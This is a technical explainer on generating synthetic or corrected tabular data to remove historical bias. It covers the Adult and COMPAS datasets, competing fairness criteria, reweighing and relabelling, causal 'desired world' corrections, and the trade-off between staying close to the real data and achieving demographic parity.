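# Synthetic data for removing historical bias from training sets

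## What historical bias is and how synthetic data is meant to remove it

Synthetic data consists of artificial records that a model generates to imitate real ones. It is used to protect privacy, since an artificial record need not correspond to any real person, and to improve fairness. An organisation that suspects discrimination in its records of past decisions can generate artificial records that leave the discrimination out, then train its later models on those. Most research on this second use concerns tables with one row per person and one column per characteristic, and a single American table appears in a large share of the experiments.

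That table is the Adult dataset. Each of its 48,842 rows describes a person who answered the US Current Population Survey in March 1994. Ronny Kohavi and Barry Becker donated it to a public machine-learning repository in 1996 (*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, 2022). The columns cover age, education, occupation, marital status, working hours, race and sex, and the usual task is to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) counted more than 300 papers on algorithmic fairness that use the dataset. It includes 32,650 men and 16,192 women, and about 30% of the men and about 11% of the women earned more than $50,000.

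A model trained on this table learns the gap. In *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, Kamiran and Calders (2011) trained a decision tree on it. The share of men predicted to have a high income was 16.48 percentage points higher than the share of women, compared with a gap of 19.45 points in the data. When they deleted the sex column and trained again, the gap was 16.65 points. Other columns act as proxies for sex. One of them records family relationship, and its values include "husband" and "wife".

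The models do worse than the data when judged by ratio instead of difference. In *A survey of bias in Machine Learning*, Besse, del Barrio and colleagues (2020) divided the women's rate of high incomes by the men's and got 0.36 for the table. All four types of model they trained, from logistic regression to a neural network, produced a lower figure. A model that seldom predicts a high income can shrink the difference while also lowering the ratio. For instance, if it predicts a high income for 20% of men and 4% of women, the gap is only 16 points, but the ratio is 0.20.

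The $50,000 threshold in the Adult dataset fell at the 76th percentile of American incomes in 1994 but at the 89th among women, so a model that predicted every woman earned less than that would be right about nine times in ten. Ding and colleagues found that a plain logistic regression was more accurate for women (92.7%) than overall (85%), so comparing accuracy between groups does not reveal the bias. They also found that equalising the two groups' predictions reduced accuracy far more with a threshold near $25,000 than with one near $50,000, so the small losses that many papers report on Adult probably understate the trade-off.

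### Historical bias and other faults in data

Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, define historical bias as a mismatch between the world as it is and the values or objectives a model should carry forward. It can exist even in perfectly sampled and measured data. Their example is an image search for "CEO". In 2018 women ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies, so results with 5% women would be accurate, but whether the results should reflect that proportion is a separate question. Google changed its results to show more women.

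Representation bias, by contrast, occurs when the data has too few examples of some group, so the model performs badly on that group. Suresh and Guttag imagine an engineer whose smile detector fails more often on women and improves after she collects more pictures of women. More data does not reduce historical bias. When Besse and colleagues randomly removed half the men from the Adult dataset, so that the models trained on as many women as men, the disparity in the predictions hardly changed.

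Measurement bias arises when a recorded value is a poor measure of what it is meant to represent, and a worse one for some groups than for others. For example, heavily policed neighbourhoods have more arrests for the same amount of crime, so a model that uses arrests to measure crime will overstate residents' risk of offending.

Measurement bias and historical bias are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. Kamiran and Calders describe an employment bureau whose past clients favoured white men for senior posts. The bureau's outcome column (the result that a model learns to predict) accurately records who got the job, so the bias is historical. But if the column is used to measure who would have done the job well, it is wrong, and the same data has measurement bias. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) defines historical bias as existing where a relevant variable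 depends on a sensitive characteristic "but in principle it should not". To apply this definition, the analyst has to assume how alike the groups really are. The same work points out that skewed sampling can produce correlations that look much like historical bias. No statistic computed from the table alone can distinguish the two.

### What a generator does

A generator is a model that learns how often each combination of values occurs in a table and then draws new rows with similar frequencies. One simple kind works column by column, drawing a sex, then an education level from those common among people of that sex, then an occupation given both, and so on through the remaining columns, including income. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, produces whole rows at once. One network generates rows, a second classifies rows as real or generated, and the first is trained to make the second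 misclassify its output. Generators of all designs are typically trained to minimise a statistical distance between the real distribution and the learned one (Qian, Cebere and van der Schaar, 2023, *Synthcity*). Fidelity is how closely the resulting synthetic data matches the real distribution.

An accurate generator therefore copies the bias. In Adult, 30% of men and 11% of women have high incomes. A generator that gave men and women high incomes equally often would match the real distribution less closely than one that kept those rates, so ordinary training steers away from it. Diffusion models, which turn random noise into records step by step, have closed most of the quality gap to real tables, but according to *FairDiffuseVQVAE* (2026) they still inherit the training data's statistical bias. Language models that write new rows after seeing a few examples can make the problem worse. When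 *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation* (2025) added bias to the examples, the bias passed into the synthetic rows and then into classifiers trained on them.

To remove historical bias, the generator has to target a distribution that lacks the bias but otherwise stays as close as possible to the real one. The synthetic table then replaces the real one. Qian and colleagues distinguish this from the more common practice of generating extra records for a small group and adding them to the real data, which addresses under-representation. A predictive model later trained on the corrected dataset is called a downstream model.

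### Four criteria of fairness

"Lacks the bias" needs a definition that a computer can check. Let A be the protected attribute (a characteristic, such as sex, that should not unfairly affect decisions), Y the true outcome and Ŷ the model's prediction, with 1 as the favourable value. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a loan, and 50 of the men and 20 of the women would repay it.

- Demographic parity, or statistical parity, requires favourable predictions at the same rate in each group: P(Ŷ=1 | A=man) = P(Ŷ=1 | A=woman). The lender meets it by approving 40 men and 40 women.
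- Equal opportunity applies the rule only to people whose true outcome is favourable: P(Ŷ=1 | Y=1, A=man) = P(Ŷ=1 | Y=1, A=woman). Approving 40 of the 50 men who would repay and 16 of the 20 such women meets it, at 80% each.
- Equalized odds keeps that condition and adds the same one for everybody else: P(Ŷ=1 | Y=0, A=man) = P(Ŷ=1 | Y=0, A=woman). The lender must also approve, say, 5 of the 50 men who would default and 8 of the 80 such women, or 10% each.
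- Conditional fairness compares only people who are alike on features E that the analyst accepts as legitimate: P(Ŷ=1 | E=e, A=man) = P(Ŷ=1 | E=e, A=woman) for every value e. Kamiran and Calders give the case of car insurance. If an insurer refuses half of all drivers with two or more past accidents and a tenth of the rest, and 40 of 100 men but 20 of 100 women have such a record, it turns away 26 men and 18 women and still meets the criterion.

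These criteria conflict. The lender who satisfies equalized odds approves 45 men and 24 women, which fails demographic parity, because the groups have different base rates (the share of each group with a favourable outcome). When both groups have the same true positive rate (TPR) and the same false positive rate (FPR), their approval rates differ by (TPR − FPR) × (difference in base rates), here 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. This gap is zero only if the base rates match or if the model is useless because it approves good and bad risks equally often.

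The choice between equalized odds and demographic parity also matters for historical bias. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) defines equalized odds as independence of Ŷ and A given Y, and demographic parity as independence of Ŷ and A. Checking equalized odds requires the recorded Y, so if past discrimination shaped those records, a model can pass the test and still reproduce the discrimination. Demographic parity avoids this problem because it doesn't use Y, but it treats every difference in base rates as something to remove. Researchers report how far a model or a table falls short of parity as either a difference or a ratio. For the ratio, they often borrow the 0.8 threshold of the "four-fifths rule" from American employment law. The Adult dataset has a ratio of 0.36.

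### Correcting the data before anyone trains on it

Developers can correct bias in the training data (pre-processing), while training the model (in-processing) or in the finished model's predictions (post-processing). Synthetic data is a form of pre-processing. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 341 publications and found that 123 used pre-processing, 212 used in-processing and 56 used post-processing, with some using more than one.

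The older methods in that group edit the real table. Kamiran and Calders illustrate theirs with ten job applicants, where four of the five men and two of the five women got the job. One method, relabelling, changes the recorded outcomes. A ranking model scores each applicant's chance of being hired, and the method then switches the highest-scoring rejected women to "hired" and an equal number of the lowest-scoring hired men to "rejected". The number of switches each way is the gap in hiring rates times the number of women times the number of men, divided by the total number of applicants: 0.4 × 5 × 5 / 10 = 1. The same formula gives about 2,100 switches each way for the full Adult dataset.

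Reweighing leaves the outcomes alone and changes how much each row counts in training. The weight of a row is the share of such rows one would expect if sex and outcome were independent, divided by the share actually observed:

W(a, y) = P(A=a) × P(Y=y) / P(A=a, Y=y)

Half the applicants are women and 60% of all applicants were hired, so if hiring were independent of sex, hired women would make up 30% of the table. They make up only 20%, so each gets a weight of 30/20, or 1.5. Rejected women get 0.67, hired men 0.75 and the one rejected man 2. After weighting, the hiring rate is three in five for both sexes. For learning methods that cannot handle weights, Kamiran and Calders duplicate and delete rows instead, preferably those near the decision boundary. This variant reduced the decision tree's gap on the Adult dataset from 16.48 points to 3.32 and its accuracy from 86.05% to 84.3%, both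 measured on unaltered data.

Generators take the same idea further by replacing all the rows. The earliest that Hort and colleagues list date from 2017 and 2018; one of them fitted a causal network to the data, modified it to reduce discrimination and drew a new table from it. *FairFinGAN* (2026) describes two later generators, TabFairGAN, which adds an unfairness penalty to GAN training, and DECAF, which uses causal structure to remove bias during generation. *TABFAIRGDT* (2025) uses decision trees instead of neural networks and resamples the values in their leaves, so that outcome and protected attribute become independent while each keeps its overall distribution.

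The case for the extra work of generating synthetic data rests on two promises. The first is that the corrected dataset keeps everything useful in the real one and loses only the bias. Tiwald, Ebert and Soukup (2021) gave an early demonstration on the Adult dataset in *Representative & Fair Synthetic Data*. Their generator raised the share of high earners among women from about 10% to 22% and lowered it among men from about 30% to 25%. The overall share of high earners stayed the same, as did nearly all the correlations between other pairs of columns.

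The other promise is that once a dataset has been corrected, any model trained on it should be fair without a further fairness step. Kamiran and Calders claimed only that a classifier trained on discrimination-free data is "likely" to discriminate less. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) states that fair training data does not guarantee an unbiased model.

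## Deciding which differences between groups to remove

Both promises depend on somebody having already decided which part of a gap between groups is bias. The data alone cannot show which part that is. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to a university, which admits 50 of the men and 30 of the women. A biased assessor may have turned away 20 women who were as good as the men who got in. The assessor may instead have judged everyone accurately, but the women had gone to worse schools and were less prepared. Or the women may have applied more often for courses with few places. A table of sex and admission decisions looks the same in all three cases, so an algorithm that has only the table must treat them alike.

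But the right correction depends on the cause. If the assessor was biased, some recorded rejections are wrong and should change. If schooling was unequal, the assessments are accurate, and whether to change the decisions depends on whether the university should make up for what the schools did. If the groups made different choices, there may be nothing to correct. Extra columns, such as exam marks, could show whether the rejected women were as well prepared as the admitted men, but someone would still have to decide whether the marks are fair.

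### Two assumptions about what records measure

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, distinguish the qualities a decision-maker cares about (the "construct space") from those recorded in the data (the "observed space"). An admissions office may want applicants with grit, for example, but have only their scores on a self-report questionnaire. Nobody can inspect the construct space, so any claim that a decision is fair needs an assumption about it.

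One assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that the recorded features reflect merit. Formally, some mapping from the construct space to the observed space changes the distance between any two people by no more than a small ε, so applicants with similar records have similar ability. The rival assumption, "we're all equal", is that the groups have almost the same distribution of merit, whatever the records show. Here ε limits the Wasserstein distance between the groups, which measures how far one distribution would have to move to match the other. As a reason to doubt the records, Friedler and colleagues cite research showing that verbal questions on the SAT, an American admissions test, work differently for African American students.

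"We're all equal" can be a policy as well as a factual assumption. A university may accept that the groups differ by the time they apply, for instance because of their schools, and choose not to hold the difference against anyone. The mathematics is the same in both cases. Which differences to remove therefore depends partly on whether the university cares about merit at the time of admission, merit at birth, or the merit applicants would have had if they had all grown up in the same social class.

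Each assumption supports a different criterion. If records reflect merit, people with similar records should get similar decisions, even when that leaves a gap between groups. If groups are alike in merit but the records are biased, the groups should get favourable decisions at the same rate (demographic parity). Friedler and colleagues proved a guarantee for each pairing and showed that it fails when the criteria are swapped. In their counterexample, the groups differ in merit and the records exaggerate the difference. Treating similar records alike then carries the exaggeration into the decisions, while equal rates penalise the better-qualified group. Many real datasets may be like this, and neither assumption can be used to work out how much of the gap to keep.

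Equal opportunity and equalized odds both use the recorded outcome, so they assume that it is accurate ("what you see is what you get"). *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) gives reoffending as an example. The records show arrests, and the true rate of reoffending is usually impossible to measure, so nobody can confirm the assumption from the data.

### An admissions gap that disappears within departments

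Now add a column for the department each person applied to.

| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted | Rate for each sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 45 of 75 | 15 of 25 | 60% |
| English | 5 of 25 | 15 of 75 | 20% |
| Both | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 50% and 30% |

The overall admission rate is 20 percentage points lower for women, yet each department admits men and women at the same rate. The gap arises because most of the women applied to English, which is harder to get into. Qureshi and colleagues (2016) describe a similar real case, in which women tended to apply to more competitive departments and an analysis by department found a small bias in their favour. They treat department as an explanatory feature, which is a feature that is linked to the protected attribute but that decisions may legitimately use.

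Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders, in *Handling Conditional Discrimination*, objected that earlier correction methods removed the whole gap, including the part that such features explain. *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (2023) gives a formula for the explained part:

D_expl = Σ [P(e | man) − P(e | woman)] × P*(admitted | e)

The sum runs over the values e of the explanatory feature, here the two departments, and P* is the average of the men's and women's admission rates in each department. The sum is (0.75 − 0.25) × 0.6 + (0.25 − 0.75) × 0.2 = 0.20, which is the entire gap. If engineering had admitted only 10 of its 25 women, the gap would be 0.25 and the explained part 0.15, leaving 0.10 to remove.

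Removing a gap that is explained by department creates a new gap within departments. Reweighing the original table with the formula of Kamiran and Calders brings the overall rate to 40% for both sexes. But the weighted rate becomes 70% for women and 50% for men in engineering, and 28% for women and 14% for men in English. A model that uses sex and department would learn to prefer women in both departments.

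This changes if the choice of department is itself a result of discrimination, for example because schools steered girls away from the mathematics that engineering requires. Department is then a proxy for sex, the full 20 points count as bias, and the corrected dataset needs different values in the department column as well as the admissions column. The table does not determine what those values should be. If both sexes split evenly between the departments, the university admits 40 men and 40 women, and each department admits as many people as before. If women instead apply in the same pattern as men, at the same admission rates, the university admits 50 men and 50 women and needs 20 more places.

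Analysts face this choice for every column related to the protected attribute. *Visual Analysis of Discrimination in Machine Learning* (2020) accepts a student's choice of major as a justified path from race to admission but rejects postcode, and concludes that the distinction requires human knowledge of the task. For salaries, *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* accepts working hours but rejects the "husband" or "wife" entry, both of which appear in the Adult dataset. Working hours can also be disputed, since someone who looks after children may have little choice about them. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) warns that a decision-maker who picks the legitimate features can manipulate the result. The university in the example could clear itself by listing department as legitimate. The paper recommends leaving the choice to domain experts or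 legal officers.

### When the records themselves are wrong

Sometimes the suspicion is more specific: the records of one group are faulty in a known way. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, asked when a learner could still find the rule that would be most accurate on unbiased data. They assume that this rule accepts the same fraction of both groups and is wrong about the same share of people, η, in each, with the errors falling at random. The disadvantaged group makes up a share r of the population, and its records can suffer two kinds of damage:

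- **Under-representation:** each person with a favourable outcome stays in the table only with probability β.
- **Flipped labels:** each favourable outcome in the table turns into an unfavourable one with probability ν.

If η = 1/3 and the best rule would accept 90 people from the disadvantaged group, 60 of them have favourable outcomes and 30 do not. If β is also 1/3, only 20 of those 60 remain in the damaged table. Unfavourable outcomes then outnumber favourable ones by 30 to 20, so the most accurate rule on that table rejects everyone in the group.

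Requiring equal opportunity during training can prevent this. A model that rejects the whole disadvantaged group must then reject the whole advantaged group as well, which costs far too many errors if that group is large. The best rule still passes the requirement, because the damage hits favourable outcomes at random and so leaves its true positive rate unchanged. For under-representation, the learner recovers the best rule whenever

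(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r((1 − η)β − η) > 0

When both kinds of damage occur together, recovery is guaranteed for any β above 0 and any ν below 1 if the disadvantaged group is at most a quarter of the population and η is below 1/3.

Other remedies work in fewer cases. Equalized odds works when people are missing from the data but fails when labels are flipped, because the best rule accepts qualified people whose labels were flipped, and they count as false positives. A demographic parity constraint on the model fails even when people are only missing. If half of each group is qualified and half of the qualified people in one group are missing, the best rule accepts a third of that group's remaining records and half of the other's, which violates parity.

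Reweighting is the remedy closest to a corrected dataset. It gives the disadvantaged group's favourable outcomes more weight until the base rates match. This recovers the best rule when the data has only missing records or only flipped labels, but it can fail when the data has both. Suppose 200 of 800 people in the group deserve acceptance, the same share as in the other group, and the best rule makes no errors. Two-thirds of the remaining 600 are missing from the dataset, and half of the 200 are wrongly labelled unfavourable. The dataset then has 400 people from the group, 100 of them with favourable labels. The base rate is still 25%, so reweighting changes nothing. Because half of the people who deserve acceptance have unfavourable labels, rejecting the whole group produces no more errors on this data than the best rule does.

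These results assume that the two groups have equal true base rates, a version of "we're all equal". Blum and Stangl concede that this may be unrealistic in some settings, but find it plausible for alleged crimes with similar rates across groups but very different arrest rates. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2023) extends the theorem to any data distribution and any class of models, provided that the most accurate model on the unbiased data is already fair and robust. Researchers can check such claims by deliberately adding bias to clean data, as *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (2022) does, but nobody has a clean version of real records. *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness* (Sharma, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2025) adds that a fairness audit on biased data can also mislead.

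### A fictitious, normatively desired world

Another approach starts by imagining the world the data ought to have come from. In *What Is Fairness?*, Bothmann, Peters and Bischl (2022) build on Aristotle's principle that equals deserve equal treatment and unequals unequal treatment. Who counts as equal for a given task is a moral and political judgement. They propose making this judgement in a "fictitious, normatively desired" world, where people keep their own sex or race but these protected attributes have no causal effect on the outcome, either directly or through other features.

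Real data can only approximate such a world. Bothmann and colleagues sketch a method that moves each person in the disadvantaged group to the same rank in the other group's distribution and leaves the other group's records unchanged. They tried it on the COMPAS data, which records whether American criminal defendants reoffended within two years. A non-White man of 63 with 23 prior offences was counted as having 15, and his predicted chance of reoffending fell from 0.83 to 0.30. Predictions for non-White defendants fell by 9.2 percentage points on average, though they rose for 24% of them. They present the experiment as an illustration with a simplified causal model, and changes this large show how much the predictions depend on getting that model right.

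Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025), in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, connect the idea to the view that "we're all equal". In the desired world, the outcome is independent of the protected attribute, so base rates match and demographic parity no longer conflicts with equalized odds. They corrected 83,808 Wisconsin mortgage applications from 2022, in which lenders had approved 67.9% of White applicants and 48.6% of Black applicants. Predicted approval rates for the two groups differed by about 19 percentage points in models trained on the uncorrected records and about 1 point in models trained on the corrected ones. AUC, the chance that a model scores a random approved application above a random rejected one, stayed at about 0.71. But they also used corrected records to test the models trained on corrected records, so the AUC of those models measures agreement with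 the approximated desired world rather than with lenders' actual decisions.

To build this world, an analyst needs a causal graph, which is a diagram with an arrow from each column to every column it influences. *Privilege Scores* (2025), a later paper on the same idea, calls this requirement an "obvious drawback". Analysts can seldom infer the direction of the arrows from the data, so experts have to supply much of the graph. The methods also assume that no unrecorded factor influences two columns. If family income affects both the choice of department and the chance of admission but is not in the table, the estimated effect of department will be wrong. People missing from the table cause a similar problem, because whatever removed them can create links between columns that no graph of those columns represents. An incorrect graph can leave part of the protected attribute's effect in the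 data.

The question about departments is also a question of whether to remove the effect that sex has on admission through department. Bothmann and colleagues would remove it, arguing that many current laws forbid any distinction by protected attribute. Leininger and colleagues did the same for mortgages, but they note that other researchers consider some paths fair and keep them, and that the right answer depends on the case.

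### Whose values the corrected data contains

A university that publishes the corrected table builds its own view of fairness into the data. Someone who thinks the women chose English freely would call that table false and could not change it back. The usual reply is that leaving the data alone is also a choice. Anyone who trains a model on the original table relies on the assumption that "what you see is what you get", even if they haven't thought about it. Friedler and colleagues ask researchers to state such assumptions openly.

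No table is neutral, but other people can check an untouched table against the university's files and then apply their own correction. They can do neither with a corrected table unless the university also keeps the original and describes what it changed. A written account also matters because, as Bothmann and colleagues point out, no technique can repair the result if the norms behind it are discriminatory. They therefore want those norms to be transparent and open to public debate.

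### What to write down before fitting a generator

Bothmann and colleagues reduce the moral questions to three: which attributes to protect, what makes people equal for the task, and how a person's merit should determine their treatment. The last mostly concerns the use of a model after training. For the dataset itself, the organisation should record:

- what the outcome column is supposed to measure, and at what point in a person's life;
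- the protected attributes, and whether combinations such as race and sex together need separate attention;
- whether it trusts the outcome column for every group and, if not, whether it suspects missing people, wrong labels or both, and on what outside evidence;
- the features that may legitimately explain a gap, with the reason for each and the name of whoever decided;
- the causal graph, if the method needs one, with the disputed arrows marked;
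- the fairness criterion the corrected data has to meet, and the pattern it should move towards, since in the admissions example an even split between departments admits 40 women and the men's pattern admits 50.

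## How close a fair dataset can stay to the real one

An organisation that has settled on a fairness criterion still has to choose among the many tables that meet it. A table in which nobody has a high income satisfies demographic parity and is useless. The usual answer is to take the fair table that differs least from the real one. Abdel-Azim, Wang and Lin (2026), in *Harnessing Synthetic Data from Generative AI for Statistical Inference*, write this as a constrained optimisation:

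Q* = the Q that minimises D(Q, P), subject to Fair(Q) ≥ τ

P is the distribution learned from the real data, Q is a candidate replacement, and D measures how much they differ. Fair(Q) is Q's fairness score, and τ is the lowest acceptable score. How close a fair Q can stay to P depends on both D and the fairness criterion, as a small table shows.

### Three fair versions of one table

Suppose a table has 500 men and 500 women, and 30% of the men and 11% of the women have high incomes, roughly as in Adult. That makes 150 men and 55 women, or 205 people in all. For the outcome column to satisfy demographic parity, both groups need the same rate, r. If r lies between 11% and 30%, the number of outcomes that change is

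500 × (0.30 − r) + 500 × (r − 0.11) = 95

The r cancels out, so every common rate in that range costs 95 changes, and a rate outside the range costs more.

| Common rate | Men's outcomes changed | Women's outcomes changed | High incomes in total | KL divergence from the real table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20.5% (totals kept) | 47.5 | 47.5 | 205 | 0.041 bits |
| 30% (women raised) | 0 | 95 | 300 | 0.075 bits |
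| 11% (men lowered) | 95 | 0 | 110 | 0.096 bits |

The half-people are averages. In whole people, 103 high incomes in each group takes 95 changes and adds one to the total.

The last column uses Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the most common choice of D in this work:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂(P(x) / Q(x))

The sum has one term for each kind of record x. Each term compares how common that kind is in P and Q, and weights the result by how common it is in P. The total is zero only if P and Q are identical. High-earning men make up 15% of the real table and 10.25% of the version that keeps the totals, so they contribute 0.15 × log₂(0.15 / 0.1025) = 0.082 bits. Low-earning men contribute −0.064, high-earning women −0.049 and low-earning women 0.072, for a total of 0.041 bits.

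This is also the mutual information between sex and income, the amount by which knowing a person's sex reduces uncertainty about their income. The uncertainty is 0.732 bits for someone of unknown sex and averages 0.691 bits once their sex is known. Sex accounts for less than 6% of the uncertainty, even though men are almost three times as likely as women to have a high income. A corrected table can therefore be very close to the real one on this measure even if it has no income gap between men and women.

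No table with equal rates can have a divergence from the real one below 0.041 bits. The other two versions diverge more because any change to the overall rate or the group sizes adds to the divergence. Raising the women's rate has the advantage of leaving every man's record intact. But it also produces 300 high incomes instead of 205, so if the outcome were a loan approval, a model trained on the table would learn to approve many more people. Keeping the totals avoids this but changes both groups' rates.

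The number of outcomes that must change also depends on the sizes of the groups. Adult has about two men for every woman, so raising the women's rate of positive outcomes to the men's changes about 3,100 outcomes, while equalizing the rates and keeping the total number of positive outcomes the same changes about 4,200.

The nearest fair table depends on how distance is measured. KL divergence is not symmetric, and if the analyst minimises D(Q‖P) instead, with the group sizes fixed, the nearest fair table has a common rate of 18.7%. Total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between cells, is 0.095 for all three versions, so it cannot rank them. In *Optimal Pre-Processing to Achieve Fairness and Its Relationship with Total Variation Barycenter*, Farokhi (2021) minimises total variation while limiting how much the groups' features may differ. This is a linear programme,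 which computers can solve efficiently, and the total variation between the old and new data limits how much a model's success can change.

*FairWASP* (2023) measures closeness to the original data by Wasserstein distance and pulls each group's rate towards the original overall rate. It gives every row a whole-number weight, so the correction only copies or deletes rows, and any learning method can use the resulting table. *Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints* (2026) gives a formula for the nearest fair weighting in KL divergence, which multiplies row i's weight by exp(−λ·g(i)) and then rescales the weights. The term g(i) is the row's contribution to each measure of unfairness, and λ holds one number per fairness constraint. The resulting divergence measures how far the correction moves the weights from the original ones.

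### The base-rate gap and prediction error

A dataset close to the real one may still produce inaccurate models. In *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved a limit on accuracy that applies to every predictor with demographic parity, regardless of how it was trained.

The proof needs only a little arithmetic. A predictor with parity gives favourable predictions to the same share r of each group. If 30% of men have high incomes and the model predicts high incomes for a share r of them, it must be wrong about at least |0.30 − r| of the men. It must likewise be wrong about at least |r − 0.11| of the women. Those two distances add up to at least 0.19 wherever r lies. In general,

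error among men + error among women ≥ |base rate of men − base rate of women|

The 1,000-person table meets this limit exactly. A model that reproduced the 20.5% version perfectly would disagree with the recorded outcomes for 9.5% of men and 9.5% of women. A model that reproduced the 30% version perfectly would disagree for 19% of women and no men. Either model makes 95 errors, and at least one group has an error rate of 9.5% or more. If discrimination shaped the recorded outcomes, some of these errors may be corrections.

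The limit applies to the sum of the two groups' error rates, regardless of group size, so a low overall error rate can coexist with a high one in the smaller group. In the cleaned version of Adult that Zhao and Gordon used, 67.3% of people are men, and the base rates are 31.0% for men and 11.3% for women. The two error rates must therefore add up to at least 19.7 percentage points, but if all the errors fell on women, the overall error rate could be as low as 6.4%.

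If parity is only approximate, the limit loosens by the size of the remaining gap in predictions. Zhao and Gordon tested this by training a neural network on the Adult dataset together with an adversary, a second network that learns to recover a person's sex from the first network's internal features. The more weight they put on defeating the adversary, the less the predictions depended on sex.

| Weight on the adversary | Overall error | Sum of the two groups' errors | Gap in predicted high incomes |
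|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 15.7% | 27.5 points | 18.9 points |
| 1 | 16.2% | 28.6 points | 11.3 points |
| 5 | 16.6% | 29.5 points | 3.2 points |
| 50 | 20.1% | 36.0 points | 2.8 points |

At a weight of 5, the theoretical minimum for the sum is 19.7 − 3.2 = 16.5 points, far below the actual 29.5. This minimum applies to total error, and the network already made many mistakes before parity was required, so removing most of the gap added less than one point of overall error. Removing the last 0.4 points of the gap added another 3.5 points. Ding and colleagues showed that Adult's high income threshold makes such losses look smaller than they would be elsewhere.

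### Limits on the change to each person

The version that keeps the totals leaves open which men lose their high incomes and which women gain them. Calmon, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Optimized Data Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention*, let an optimiser decide. For each combination of protected attributes, features and outcome, it finds the probability of replacing the features and outcome with each possible alternative. The protected attributes stay as they are. The replacements must keep the overall distribution of features and outcomes as close as possible to the original, subject to two kinds of limit:

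- **Discrimination:** each group's outcome rate may differ from a target rate, or from the other groups' rates, by at most a proportion ε.
- **Distortion:** for every combination, the expected size of the change may not exceed a budget c.

The limit on distortion is essential because the distance leaves out the protected attributes. Without the limit, the optimiser could replace each person's features and outcome with those of someone drawn at random from the whole population. This would have the same effect as shuffling the sex column: the features and outcomes would keep the same joint distribution but lose any link to sex. By this measure the fair dataset would be perfect, yet it would discard everything known about each individual. The method also alters the features of the people a trained model is later used on, so decisions about them would be based on a stranger's record. A limit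 on the average change would not be enough, since it would permit large changes to rare kinds of people.

With common distance measures, the optimisation is convex, so a solver cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best, but there may be no solution. Calmon and colleagues tried the method on about 5,000 COMPAS records, with race and sex as protected attributes. With a distortion budget of 0.25, they found no solution when ε was around 0.2 or lower. When ε was above 0.59, the original data already met the fairness requirement.

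Calmon and colleagues then doubled the budget and set ε to 0.1. Recorded reoffending fell from 59.3% to 40.4% among African-American men and from 43.0% to 40.4% among Caucasian men. The rates for women in the two groups stayed at 39.3% and 36.7%. The overall rate fell because they had put a prohibitive penalty on changing anyone's outcome to "reoffended". For young African-American men who had reoffended, the most likely change was to the outcome, and the second most likely was a move into the 25–45 age group. Some corrected records therefore contain false ages as well as false outcomes.

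On the Adult dataset, Calmon and colleagues used the original overall rate as the target for every group. The distribution of features and outcomes moved by only 0.014, measured as twice the total variation. This distance ignores sex, so it doesn't measure how far the link between income and sex moved. By the same measure, the 20.5% version of the 1,000-person table is at distance zero from the real one. Calmon and colleagues acknowledge that the original rate may perpetuate bias and call the choice of a fairer target "largely an open question".

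### Keeping every other link

Could a corrected table drop the link between sex and outcome and keep all the others? Loukas and Chung (2023), in *Demographic Parity*, set three conditions:

- **Parity:** the outcome is independent of the protected attributes, and both keep their original totals.
- **Utility:** the outcome keeps its original joint distribution with the unprotected features.
- **Realism:** the protected attributes keep their original joint distribution with those features.

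Loukas and Chung choose the table with the smallest D(Q‖P) among those that meet all three conditions, and they prove that it is unique. Iterative proportional fitting finds this table by starting from the real frequencies and rescaling the cells to meet each condition in turn. Rescaling for the second condition slightly upsets the first, so the procedure repeats the cycle until the numbers settle.

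Applying the three conditions to the university from the previous section, where most women chose the department that is harder to get into, gives these admission rates:

| Department | Men, real | Men, corrected | Women, real | Women, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 60% | 51% | 60% | 86% |
| English | 20% | 6% | 20% | 25% |

The university now admits 40 men and 40 women, each department admits as many people as before, and the same people apply to each. Removing the link between sex and admission while keeping every other link between two columns required changing the relationship among all three. Every table that meets the three conditions, whether or not it minimises the KL divergence, admits at least 80% of the women who applied to engineering and at most 53% of the men. The corrected table therefore favours women within departments, as reweighing did.

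Sometimes no table meets the conditions, although Loukas and Chung write that their approach can always remove the bias. Suppose 120 of the 150 high-earning men in the 1,000-person table have "husband" in the family relationship column. Keeping that column's links with sex and income means keeping at least 120 high-earning men, but parity allows only 102.5. Loukas and Chung's experiments used broader features, such as age group and education, which are much weaker proxies for sex.

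In one experiment, Loukas and Chung used American wage records from 1981 to 2013, with gender and race as protected attributes and five ranges of hourly pay as the outcome. A little under half of white men earned up to $20 an hour, compared with more than 90% of Hispanic women. They drew simulated training and test sets from the records and used each corrected distribution directly as a predictor. Enforcing parity alone reduced the disparity, but part of it returned on test data. With all three conditions enforced, the only remaining disparity was sampling noise, and the predictions matched the real relationship between pay and the unprotected features about as well as predictions from uncorrected data did.

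Random forests, which are collections of decision trees, gave a similar result when trained on synthetic versions of the Adult dataset. Trained on uncorrected synthetic data, the forests predicted high incomes for each disadvantaged group at less than 80% of the rate for white men. Enforcing parity alone removed part of this disparity, and enforcing the full set of conditions removed all but what the forests' generalisation error could explain. The evidence covers only tables with a few coarse columns. The number of possible records at least doubles with each added column, though the method reduces the computation by ignoring combinations of features that nobody in the data has.

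The method also relies on downstream models using the protected attributes. The utility condition keeps the relationship between the outcome and the other features unchanged, so a model trained without the sex column would learn the same thing from the corrected table as from the real one.

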